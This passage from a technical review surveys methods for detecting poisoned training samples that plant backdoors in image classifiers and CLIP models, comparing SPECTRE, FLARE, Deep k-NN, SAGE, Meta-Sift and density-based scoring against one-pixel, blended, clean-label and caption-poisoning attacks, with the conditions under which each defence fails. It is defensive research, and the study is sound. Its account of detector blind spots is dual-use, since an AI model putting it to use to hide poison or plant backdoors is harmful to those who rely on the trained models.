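Removing three samples now catches both poisoned ones and costs one clean one.

The condition of Tran and colleagues reflects the difference. Before whitening, the largest variance is 20, so the condition requires a squared gap between the two averages of $6\cdot 20/0.2 = 600$. After whitening, it requires only 30. The example's squared gap of 25 is slightly too small, but the score separates the groups anyway.

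The defender should whiten with the covariance of the clean samples alone. Including the poisoned samples inflates the estimated variance in the direction that separates them from the clean ones, so whitening shrinks the gap that the defender is looking for. With the covariance of all ten samples, the variance becomes 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. A defender could still compare distances from the average, but the squared distances would be close, at 3.4 for the poisoned samples and 3.1 for the farthest clean ones.

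### SPECTRE: estimating the clean shape from contaminated data

A real defender doesn't know which samples are clean, so *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses robust statistics, which estimate an average or covariance when some of the data is corrupt. Its estimator computes a covariance from all the samples and checks whether the data has more extreme values than a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that covariance should have. If it does, the estimator drops the most extreme points and repeats the process on the rest until the remaining samples look Gaussian.

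In theory, the estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $d$ dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so $d^2$ alone is almost 17 million, and each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the class onto its top $k$ directions. If $k$ is too small, the projection can lose the direction that separates the poison. If $k$ is too large, the clean data in the extra directions is far from Gaussian, which distorts the estimate. No fixed value worked for all attacks. With $k=20$, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues run the detector for many values of $k$ and keep the one that gives the highest average outlier score, which raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

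The final score is also a compromise. One option is the squared length of the whitened vector, which counts all directions equally. Another is the squared projection on the single top direction, as in the worked example. SPECTRE uses a score between the two, which the paper calls quantum entropy (QUE) scoring:

$$\tau_i = \frac{z_i^{\top} Q\, z_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

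The matrix $Q$ gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still varies more than it should. With $\alpha=0$ all directions count equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the top direction dominates. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$. In the worked example, the poisoned samples then score about 24.6 and the clean ones 1.0. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in place, scoring by plain length ($\alpha=0$) left 3, and scoring with $\alpha=4$ left none.

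Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the two older methods on CIFAR-10. Some attacks used one altered pixel as the trigger. Others divided the poison among three pixels, so that no single direction carried the whole signal. The researchers also tested attacks with a faint stripe pattern, and clean-label attacks. Each detector removed 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
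|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Stripes | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Stripes | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

Spectral Signatures did worse than chance against the stripes. It removed 750 of the 5,500 images in the class and caught 19 poisoned ones, whereas a random 750 would have included about 68. As in the worked example, the poisoned samples lie near the middle of the direction that varies most. A failed removal can also make the attack more effective. With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without any defence and 83% after Spectral Signatures had removed only clean images. SPECTRE reduced the success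 rate to zero.

The older methods look much weaker here than in their own papers, partly because the tests differ. Hayase and colleagues used other labels and triggers and tested smaller numbers of poisoned images. They reduced the dimensions for Activation Clustering with PCA, which Chen and colleagues had found less effective than ICA. But they also used knowledge of which of the method's two clusters contained more poison, which no real defender has. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example where clean and poisoned representations do not separate well.

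Robust estimation accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. Of 125 images in the three-pixel attack, the method removed none without whitening, 37 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 123 when whitening with the robust covariance. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later justified the method theoretically in a simplified setting.

SPECTRE also fails on some of the nine other label pairs reported in an appendix. It removed at least 118 of the 125 poisoned images for every pair in the one-pixel attack, but between zero and 122 in the three-pixel attack. For dogs and cats, it removed only one poisoned image, and the attack success rate rose from 53% to 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

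### FLARE: combining many layers

Hou and colleagues designed FLARE to collect evidence from every hidden layer, because poisoned and clean examples separate in different layers for different attacks. FLARE splits the whole data set at once rather than splitting each class separately.

An image network of the usual kind produces many feature maps in each layer, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position in the image. Many networks also store the average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each map, which they use for batch normalisation, a step that keeps values on a common scale during training. FLARE uses these to convert each value $a$ into

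$$\hat a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is small when $a$ is unusually high or unusually low. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its explanation requires one.) FLARE keeps only the smallest value from each map, the most abnormal one, and joins these values from all layers into one long vector per image.

It then compresses the vectors with a method that tries to preserve which samples are neighbours, and clusters them by density. Imagine gradually tightening the distance within which two samples count as neighbours. A loose group soon breaks into pieces, and a compact one holds together for longer. If a cluster first appears at density level $\lambda_s$ and breaks up at $\lambda_e$, its stability is

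$$\kappa = \lambda_e - \lambda_s.$$

FLARE splits the data into two clusters and flags the more stable one, on the assumption that samples with the same trigger form the tighter group. Ordinary classes can form tight groups too, especially in the last layers, where the network separates them. FLARE therefore discards layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster forms a single group.

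Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned.

| Label given to poisoned images | Number of attacks | Activation Clustering, true-positive rate | FLARE, true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target label | 8 | Over 90% for six, 0% for two | 98.1–100% |
| The next class in order | 7 | 0–0.04% | 95.8–100% |
| A random label | 7 | 0–0.66% | 80.5–100% |

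FLARE's false-positive rate was never above 0.27%. Four newer detectors, which rely on how the model's predictions behave instead of where samples lie in feature space, caught at most 35% of the poison in any of the 14 attacks that used several false labels.

Activation Clustering's failure on the "next class" attacks is surprising, because Chen and colleagues had used the same labelling scheme on handwritten digits and detected almost all the poisoned data. Hou and colleagues used more complicated images and a different network, and their results don't show which difference matters. Still, the near-perfect results from 2018 don't hold on harder data.

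The FLARE results also need some caution. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class, so in most of the single-label attacks the target class contained about as many poisoned images as clean ones. In the clean-label test, the attack had apparently altered every image in the target class, and FLARE removed the entire class. The network retrained after those removals classified 84.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a clean network. A network that got one class in ten entirely wrong but was otherwise as good as the clean one would score about 84.7%.

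Hou and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates with five of the attacks, and detection rates stayed close to 100%. The lowest poisoning rate was 2%, which is still 1,000 poisoned images, and they chose the range so that the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. On clean data, FLARE flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 but 2.89% of Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. FLARE's performance also depends on its stability threshold. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well against all five attacks checked, but at 0.05 the false-positive rate rose to between 34% and 41% for two of them.

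### What the detectors require

Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE need class labels. FLARE compares samples across the whole data set, but the network it uses is still a classifier trained on labels.

All of them also need a network already trained on the suspect data. Developers train a network anyway, so detection can add little time. In one of Hou and colleagues' experiments, training took 1,365 seconds and FLARE's analysis took another 180. But removing the poison usually means training a second time, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

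The poisoned samples must be a minority of the class, or the detector may mistake them for the normal part, but too few are also hard to detect. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) tested Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and a fourth detector on CIFAR-10 at several poison rates. Results improved at every rate when the network was trained with a modified procedure that strengthens its response to triggers. At 0.1%, or about 50 images, the average true-positive rate still didn't exceed 60%. The attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time at that rate, so the backdoor had not fully formed and there was less to detect. Many comparisons don't test such low rates; *PSBD* (2024), for example, used 5% and 10%.

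Most of these methods, like Spectral Signatures, need an estimate of the poison rate. SPECTRE uses this estimate in both its robust estimation and removal steps. Hayase and colleagues set it from the true number of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't know. Activation Clustering needs a rate for its size test but not for its reclassification test. FLARE has no setting for the poison rate and relies on its stability threshold instead.

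If a detector wrongly flags a group when there is no poison, accuracy falls because everything it removes is useful data. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports that a network trained on clean data was 94.1% accurate, but only 91.3% after cleaning with Spectral Signatures, 91.6% with Activation Clustering and 92.0% with SPECTRE. On poisoned data, all three methods reduced the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 100% to below 1%. Against a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, they reduced success from 93.5% to 7.3%, 31.2% and 2.4% respectively. The Activation Clustering figure is an average with a standard deviation of 41 points, so the method worked in some runs and failed badly in others.

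Newer systems still use these scores. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral scoring as a first filter in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code. For medical images, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines a sample's spectral rank within its class with a flag for membership of a small cluster. By default, the method uses the flag only if the smaller cluster is below a size limit of 0.35, because otherwise every clean class would appear to contain a poisoned minority. This limit reduces false alarms on clean data but does not eliminate them, so the evaluation includes unpoisoned data sets.

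## What does comparison with trusted clean examples add?

The detectors in the previous section estimate what is normal from the suspect data, so most of them need class labels and a poisoned group smaller than the clean one. A clean reference set can remove both requirements, because poisoned examples in the corpus don't affect it. For example, a defender with 1,000 trusted photographs can compare each suspect image with them, no matter how many other suspect images are poisoned.

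### Distance from clean data

A common way to make the comparison is the Mahalanobis distance. If the clean reference set has average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance of a sample with representation $r(x)$ is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(r(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r(x)-\mu)}.$$

This distance is the length of the vector after whitening, so a deviation counts for more in directions where clean data varies little. In the previous section's ten-sample example, the clean variances were 20 and 1. The poisoned sample at (1, 5) has $D = \sqrt{1/20 + 25/1} \approx 5.0$ and the clean sample at (6, 1) has $D = \sqrt{36/20 + 1/1} \approx 1.7$, although the clean sample has the larger ordinary distance from the average.

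High dimensions cause two difficulties. First, the formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which exists only if there are more reference examples than dimensions. A hundred trusted images are too few for a 512-dimensional representation unless the defender reduces the number of dimensions or adjusts the covariance estimate. Second, $D^2$ sums variation across all dimensions, so normal variation can mask a small signal. If clean data is roughly Gaussian, $D^2$ averages 512 in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 32. Poison that shifts a sample by five standard deviations in a single direction adds only about 25 to $D^2$.

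### Agreement with the nearest neighbours

A defender can also check whether a sample's label matches the labels of its nearest neighbours. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test for targeted attacks, in which a few slightly altered frog pictures might make a model classify one particular aeroplane photograph as a frog. The altered pictures still look like frogs, but their representations lie close to the aeroplane's, so most of their neighbours are aeroplanes. Deep k-NN finds each training sample's $k$ nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer and removes the sample if its label isn't the most common among them.

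The neighbours come from the suspect training set, so the method needs no separate reference set. It assumes the labels are correct and relies on a feature extractor (the network that computes the representations) that Peri and colleagues had already trained on clean data.

They compared it with two detectors that examine each class separately. One removes the samples farthest from the class average, which is similar to using the Mahalanobis distance but simpler. The other, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of the class and flags the samples outside it. The tests on CIFAR-10 used 16 sets of 50 poisoned images that lay close to the target image, and 102 sets of five poisoned images that surrounded it.

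| Detector | Close to target: poison removed | Clean images removed | Surrounding target: poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Poisoned samples that lie close together are each other's neighbours, so the number of neighbours compared, $k$, should be more than twice the number of poisoned samples so that clean samples outvote them. If $k$ is too large, the neighbours include samples from other classes and the method discards clean data. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. They also found that the defence weakened when the target's class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others, and that duplicating that class's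 examples solved the problem.

Later tests were less favourable. Han and colleagues put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10 and set $k$ to the class size of 5,000, well above twice the poison count. On average, Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, possibly because these attacks strictly limited how far each pixel could change, which may have kept the poison closer to its own class. The defence still kept the attack success rate to 20% or less.

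### Comparing statistics from many layers

Deep k-NN uses a single layer, whereas *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) collects evidence from all the batch-normalisation layers of a network that someone else has trained. The method applies to transfer learning, where a developer keeps such a network as a feature extractor and trains only a small classifier on top of it. It assumes that the defender has no examples known to be clean, so the defender again trusts the extractor instead.

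1. For every class $y$ and every batch-normalisation layer $i$, compute the mean $\mu_i(X_y)$ and variance $\sigma_i^2(X_y)$ of each feature map over all samples with that label, poison included.
2. Compute the same statistics, $\mu_i(x)$ and $\sigma_i^2(x)$, for each individual sample $x$.
3. Measure the distance from each sample to each class as

$$d(x,y)=\sum_i \gamma_i\Big[\beta\,\delta\big(\mu_i(x),\mu_i(X_y)\big)+(1-\beta)\,\delta\big(\sigma_i^2(x),\sigma_i^2(X_y)\big)\Big],$$

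where $\delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity, $\gamma_i$ is the weight of a layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between means and variances.

4. Remove the sample if the nearest class is not the one on its label.

The method can work even when most of a class is poisoned. Suppose clean ships lie at 0 and frogs at 10 along some line through the feature space, and an attack moves altered ship pictures to 10. With 50 clean and 70 poisoned images labelled "ship", the average of the ship class is 5.8. The poisoned images are closer to the frog average, so the method removes them, and the clean ships are closer to the ship average, so they stay. A detector that treats the majority as normal would remove the clean ships and keep the poisoned images. The example depends on the frog class being free of poison, as it was in the experiments.

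De Gaspari and colleagues used a training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, and poison budgets of up to 14% of the data. If the budget was a share of those 500 images, 14% is 70 poisoned images, more than the 50 clean images of ships. They tested the two kinds of targeted attack described above (with an improved version of the surrounding one) and a third, gradient matching, in which the poisoned images affect training in the same way as the target image with a false label would. They counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence, so the undefended success rate is 100%. These figures are averages over four network designs at the 14% budget.

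| Attack | Success after Deep k-NN | Success after Spectral Signatures | Success after batch-normalisation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to target | 8.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Surrounding target | 66.1% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 66.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 87.4–89.5% | 64.6–85.1% | about 89.6% |

Training on clean data alone also gave an accuracy of 89.6%. Deep k-NN's rule for choosing $k$ may explain its poor results. With 70 poisoned images, $k$ would have to exceed 140, but the recommended maximum for classes of 50 images is 100.

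The batch-normalisation method isn't trained on any attack, including the three used to test it. However, each of the three targets a single image and, according to De Gaspari and colleagues, pushes the poison towards the target's class. The experiments used only one pair of classes, ships and frogs, and no backdoors. A clean-label backdoor trigger doesn't have to make an image resemble another class, so these results give little evidence about whether the method would detect one.

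The published tables give attack success rates rather than the share of poison removed. In plots of 200 poisoned images per attack, most of those that overlapped with clean data had failed to poison a model, so missing them does little harm.

### Novelty detection and recognising known poison

A detector that has only clean examples performs novelty detection, flagging whatever differs from them. It could in principle catch a new kind of attack, but it also flags unusual but harmless items. A classifier trained on both clean and poisoned examples learns what separates the two. It can ignore harmless novelty, but it may not recognize a new kind of poison.

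*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a classifier of this sort, the Poisoned Data Detector. It takes embeddings from ImageBind, a pretrained model with 1.2 billion parameters that places images, text, sound and other data in a shared space. Gupta and Passerone trained four standard classifiers on these embeddings, including an SVM and a random forest. They had 500 ordinary pictures in ten ImageNet classes and 500 altered ones, and used between 100 and 500 of the 1,000 for training. The SVM classified all the remaining pictures correctly even when trained on only 100. The other classifiers were between 96.7% and 100% accurate.

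The larger evaluation covered 176,200 images: 26,000 from the same ten classes, 10,000 and 140,000 from two collections of faces, and 200 made with other attacks. Half the images in each of the first three groups were altered. The SVM again did best in all three, so the detector could handle unfamiliar subjects. The altered faces also came from a different network than the altered training images.

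But the "poison" in this study consists of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make an already trained model misclassify them. The changes reduced one such model's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%. Nobody trained a model on the altered images, so the study doesn't show that they would poison one. The results are therefore evidence that ImageBind embeddings reveal this kind of pixel noise, but only indirect evidence about poison that changes what a model learns.

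Nearly all the altered images also came from a single method, projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps. Only the last 200 images tested attacks absent from training. The detectors did well on the hundred made with the fast gradient sign method, which is essentially one step of PGD. They did worse on the hundred made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. This test contained no clean images, so it can't measure the false-positive rate. Gupta and Passerone plan to add a detector for each new attack, and they leave true novelty detection with a one-class SVM to future work.

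### Using a handful of confirmed poisons

SAGE, the detector of Han and colleagues, also uses known poison, but very little of it. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 verified images from the suspect data set, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. So few examples would overfit almost any trained classifier, so Han and colleagues train only the feature extractor, and do that on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. During training, the extractor has to predict the class of each image from its similarity to a small group of labelled images. This teaches it to place similar images close together. Detection then uses the same rule with "poisoned" and "clean" in place of the classes:

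$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,j)}}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes a sample if $\hat g(x)$ is at least 0.5. A sample that is equally similar to all 22 images scores 2/22, or 0.09, and stays. SAGE removes a sample only if it is clearly more similar to the two poisoned images than to the clean ones. If the sample is equally similar to all the clean images, the required difference in similarity is $\ln(10)/\tau$. This is about 0.18 for a $\tau$ of 13, the value the paper gives for the extractor it used. A second table implies a $\tau$ of 3.5 for what seems to be the same extractor, which would raise the difference to 0.65.

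In the tests with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, which is at most about 1% of the clean data. The success rate of the two stronger targeted attacks fell from 75–100% to at most 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success still fell from 30% to 10%. Applying the detector to 50,000 images took four minutes on one graphics processor.

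Removing poison didn't always restore full accuracy. After a gradient matching attack, the retrained networks were about 90% accurate, compared with 95% without a defence. Deep k-NN led to about the same accuracy as the other retrained networks although it removed fewer than 250 images, so the loss probably comes more from how the networks were retrained than from missing data.

Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images (1% of the data), and compared SAGE with methods that use no verified examples.

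| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 45.9–55.1% |

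The first four rows show how often the attack still succeeded. FLARE has the lowest rates in three of them, but it discarded so much clean data that the models became nearly useless. The poison rate here was below 2%, the lowest rate in FLARE's original tests. SAGE gives the best compromise on the three "Wicked" attacks, but the backdoor still works 27% to 46% of the time, which is a serious problem.

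SAGE's advantage depends on having two confirmed examples of the attack. In every experiment these came from the same attack as the rest of the poison, so SAGE was never tested on an attack absent from its verified set. The extractor was trained without any poison, but the detector used the verified examples. At a poison rate of 1%, a perfect expert would need to inspect about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. An expert who misses 86% of clean-label poison, as the professional annotators did, would need to inspect about 1,400. Han and colleagues suggest that confirmed examples could come from investigations of earlier incidents, which is more realistic when the poison is rare.

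### How large and how pure must the reference set be?

Defences vary widely in how many trusted examples they require. Han and colleagues list two that use 100 clean images and three that use 1,000. De-Pois compares the suspect model's predictions with those of a second model trained on trusted data. By default, it assumes that a fifth of the training set is verified, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%.

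Even a few poisoned examples in the reference set can severely weaken a defence. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the reference sets of five defences and measured the change in performance.

| Defence and measure | Reference set | Poisoned references | Result with clean set | Result with contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poison found | 100 | 1 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
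| MNTD, detects poisoned models: AUC | 1,000 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors: attack success | 1,000 | 30 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors: attack success | 1,000 | 8 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, trains despite false labels: accuracy | 100 | 20 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance deteriorates dramatically even when less than 1% of the references are poisoned. In this table, only I-BAU was tested at a rate that low. MW-Net was tested with 20% poisoned references, and its accuracy was still well above the 70% reached by training without a defence. Of the five methods, only the frequency detector, which looks for unusual fine patterns in images, detects individual poisoned samples, and it doesn't operate in feature space.

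Feature-space scores probably differ in how sensitive they are to a poisoned example in the trusted set. One such example among 100 moves the average by only 1% of its distance from the rest. But it could make every similar poisoned sample look safe if the score is based on the distance to the nearest reference. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a poisoned image among its 20 supposedly clean ones.

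The risk that a trusted sample contains poison depends on the poison rate. If a defender picks 100 items at random, the chance of including at least one poisoned item is 63% at a poison rate of 1%, 9.5% at 0.1%, and 0.01% at one in a million. Contamination is therefore a serious problem in benchmark experiments, where poison is common, but a smaller one for a web corpus with very rare poison, as long as the poison isn't concentrated in the part the defender samples from.

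Human inspection helps with some attacks. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, professional annotators each checked a set of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. They missed most clean-label poison but found about 92% of images with only a false label and 89% of those with both a false label and an altered picture. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, finds a clean subset automatically. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean samples makes large errors on poisoned ones. If $L$ is the model's error on a sample, the method looks for the subset

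$$B^* = \arg\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

where $\theta_B$ is the model trained on $B$. In words, it looks for the split where a model trained on one part does worst on the other, with the larger part presumed clean. Trying every split is impossible, so a small second network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 according to its error, and adjusts these weights while the model trains. Meta-Sift repeats this five times, applies the results to randomly altered copies of the images, and averages the weights. It then takes the highest-weighted samples from each class, so it needs class labels.

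On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected sets of 1,000 images that contained no poisoned images for any of the 12 attacks, at poison rates of 10% to 33% in an attacked class or 20% in the whole data set. Existing outlier detectors often selected more poisoned images than random selection did. The frequency detector found 88.5% of one kind of poison when Meta-Sift selected its reference images, 89.3% when the reference images were truly clean, and 44.9% when they were chosen at random.

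The method can't simply be extended to the whole data set, because finding some images that are certainly clean is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. On traffic signs, the selection remained largely clean up to about 2,000 images (5% of the data) against a clean-label backdoor, and up to about 4,000 against one kind of false labelling. When Han and colleagues used the ranking in reverse and discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10, they caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average.

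### How broad must it be?

A clean reference set can still be too narrow. When Han and colleagues chose SAGE's clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, the detector removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. (Their main results for the same attacks show 350 to 500 removed rather than 200, but the contrast is still large.) With 20 random examples from ten equal classes, each class has a 12% chance of being left out, and clean images from a missing class have no similar example in the reference set. Covering the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet at two images per class takes 400 verified examples. A web corpus has no fixed list of classes, so a defender can't easily check whether the reference set covers everything in it.

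The reference set can also be of higher quality than the data being screened, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the trusted images are all sharp and well lit, while ordinary web images have twice the standard deviation along some direction in feature space. If the data is Gaussian, a threshold of three reference standard deviations flags 0.27% of images like the trusted ones, but 13% of harmless web images. Widening the reference set reduces false alarms but raises the threshold that poison has to exceed. Local density scores partly avoid this tradeoff by comparing each sample with those near it, and a defender who knows where items came from can build a separate reference set for each source.

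Choosing reference examples for purity may make them less varied. Meta-Sift gives low weights to samples with large errors, which include unusual clean samples as well as poison, so it probably favours typical images. This preference did no visible harm on CIFAR-10, where the images in each class are small and similar. The feature extractor's coverage is also limited. Han and colleagues warn that an extractor trained on everyday photographs may not separate poison from clean data in medical images, and that text and other kinds of data would need their own tests.

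## How well does it work on web-scraped images and captions?

Image–caption pairs from the web have no class labels or clean reference set that covers all their subjects. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither. It compares each pair with a random batch of the same suspect data and flags pairs in unusually sparse regions of feature space.

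The experiments use CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that the vectors of matching images and captions move closer and those of mismatched ones move apart. The trained model classifies a picture by finding which caption, such as "a photo of a banana", has the closest vector. If an attacker adds a trigger to assorted pictures and gives them all captions about bananas, the model learns to place any picture with that trigger near the banana captions.

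### Measuring how isolated a sample is

Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, poison included. To score an image, they draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure the distance from the image's vector to the other image and caption vectors in the batch.

The simplest score is the k-distance, $d_k(q)$, the distance from a point $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$ by default. A point with a large k-distance has few others near it, but some regions of feature space are sparse for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An ordinary photograph of an unusual subject can have a large k-distance, and so can the points around it.

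The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the k-distance of a point with the k-distances of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. Take $k=3$ and a point with a k-distance of 0.9. If its three neighbours have k-distances of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, the ratios are 3, 2 and 1.5, and SLOF is their average, about 2.2. The point is much more isolated than its neighbours. If the neighbours' k-distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 instead, SLOF is about 1.0. The point is just as far from its neighbours as before, but that is normal for the region.

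Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) also takes account of how many dimensions the data fills locally. Where points are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. If one point needs twice the radius of another to reach its $k$-th neighbour, its surroundings are half as dense when the data lies along a line but only a quarter as dense on a surface. DAO therefore raises each ratio to a power:

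$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}.$$

Here $m_o$ is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at the neighbour $o$. The defender estimates $m_o$ from the distances around $o$. With $m_o = 2$ for all three neighbours, the isolated point in the example scores $(9+4+2.25)/3 \approx 5.1$. SLOF is the special case in which every $m_o$ is 1.

### Why rarity helps

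Unlike Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, density scoring works best when a poisoned sample is the only one in its batch. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the other 1,023 items in a batch of 1,024 are all clean with probability $0.9999^{1023}$, or about 0.90. For the batches of 2,048 used in scoring, the probability is about 0.81. When the rest of the batch is clean, a poisoned image's neighbours are clean images and captions, which are far away because training has moved triggered images to a separate region. A clean image usually has similar clean images nearby.

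Huang and colleagues present random batches mainly as a way to avoid the heavy computation of searching the whole data set, but the batches probably also make detection possible. A data set of 2.3 million pairs with a poison rate of 0.01% contains 230 poisoned pairs. In a search of the whole set, the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could easily all be poisoned, so the region around it would look as dense as normal. A random batch contains so few of the poisoned pairs that each one has no others near it.

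As expected, this advantage disappears at high enough poisoning rates. With a patch trigger, all three scores had an AUC of at least 99.6% at every rate tested from 0.01% to 5%. At 10%, k-distance's AUC was still 95.4%, but SLOF's fell to 63.0% and DAO's to 64.9%. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 images contains about 205 poisoned ones, so each poisoned image is compared mostly with other poisoned images. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ to 256, more than the number of poisoned images in the batch, all three AUCs rose to at least 99.98%.

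The number of neighbours only partly explains the results. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch already contains about 100 poisoned images, far more than 16, yet detection was still almost perfect. The poisoned images must have been farther from one another than clean images usually are, so even a poisoned neighbour was fairly distant.

A defender who doesn't know the poison rate could use $k=256$ from the start, because results at the usual low rates changed little between $k=16$ and $k=256$. Local dimensionality alone is a much less dependable score. Its AUC fell from 99.3% at a poison rate of 0.01% to 69.8% at 0.1% and 0.3% at 1%. An AUC near zero means poisoned images almost always scored lower than clean ones, so removing the highest-scoring images would discard only clean data.

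### Results with two image encoders

The main tests used CC3M, a list of about 3.3 million web images with captions. Many links had expired, so Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They tried ten attacks, with between about 230 and 2,300 poisoned pairs, and trained CLIP with two image encoders. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that divides the image into squares and relates them to one another. The table shows six of the ten attacks.

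| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | k-distance AUC | SLOF AUC | ViT-B/16: attack success | k-distance AUC | SLOF AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Faint blended picture | 75.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
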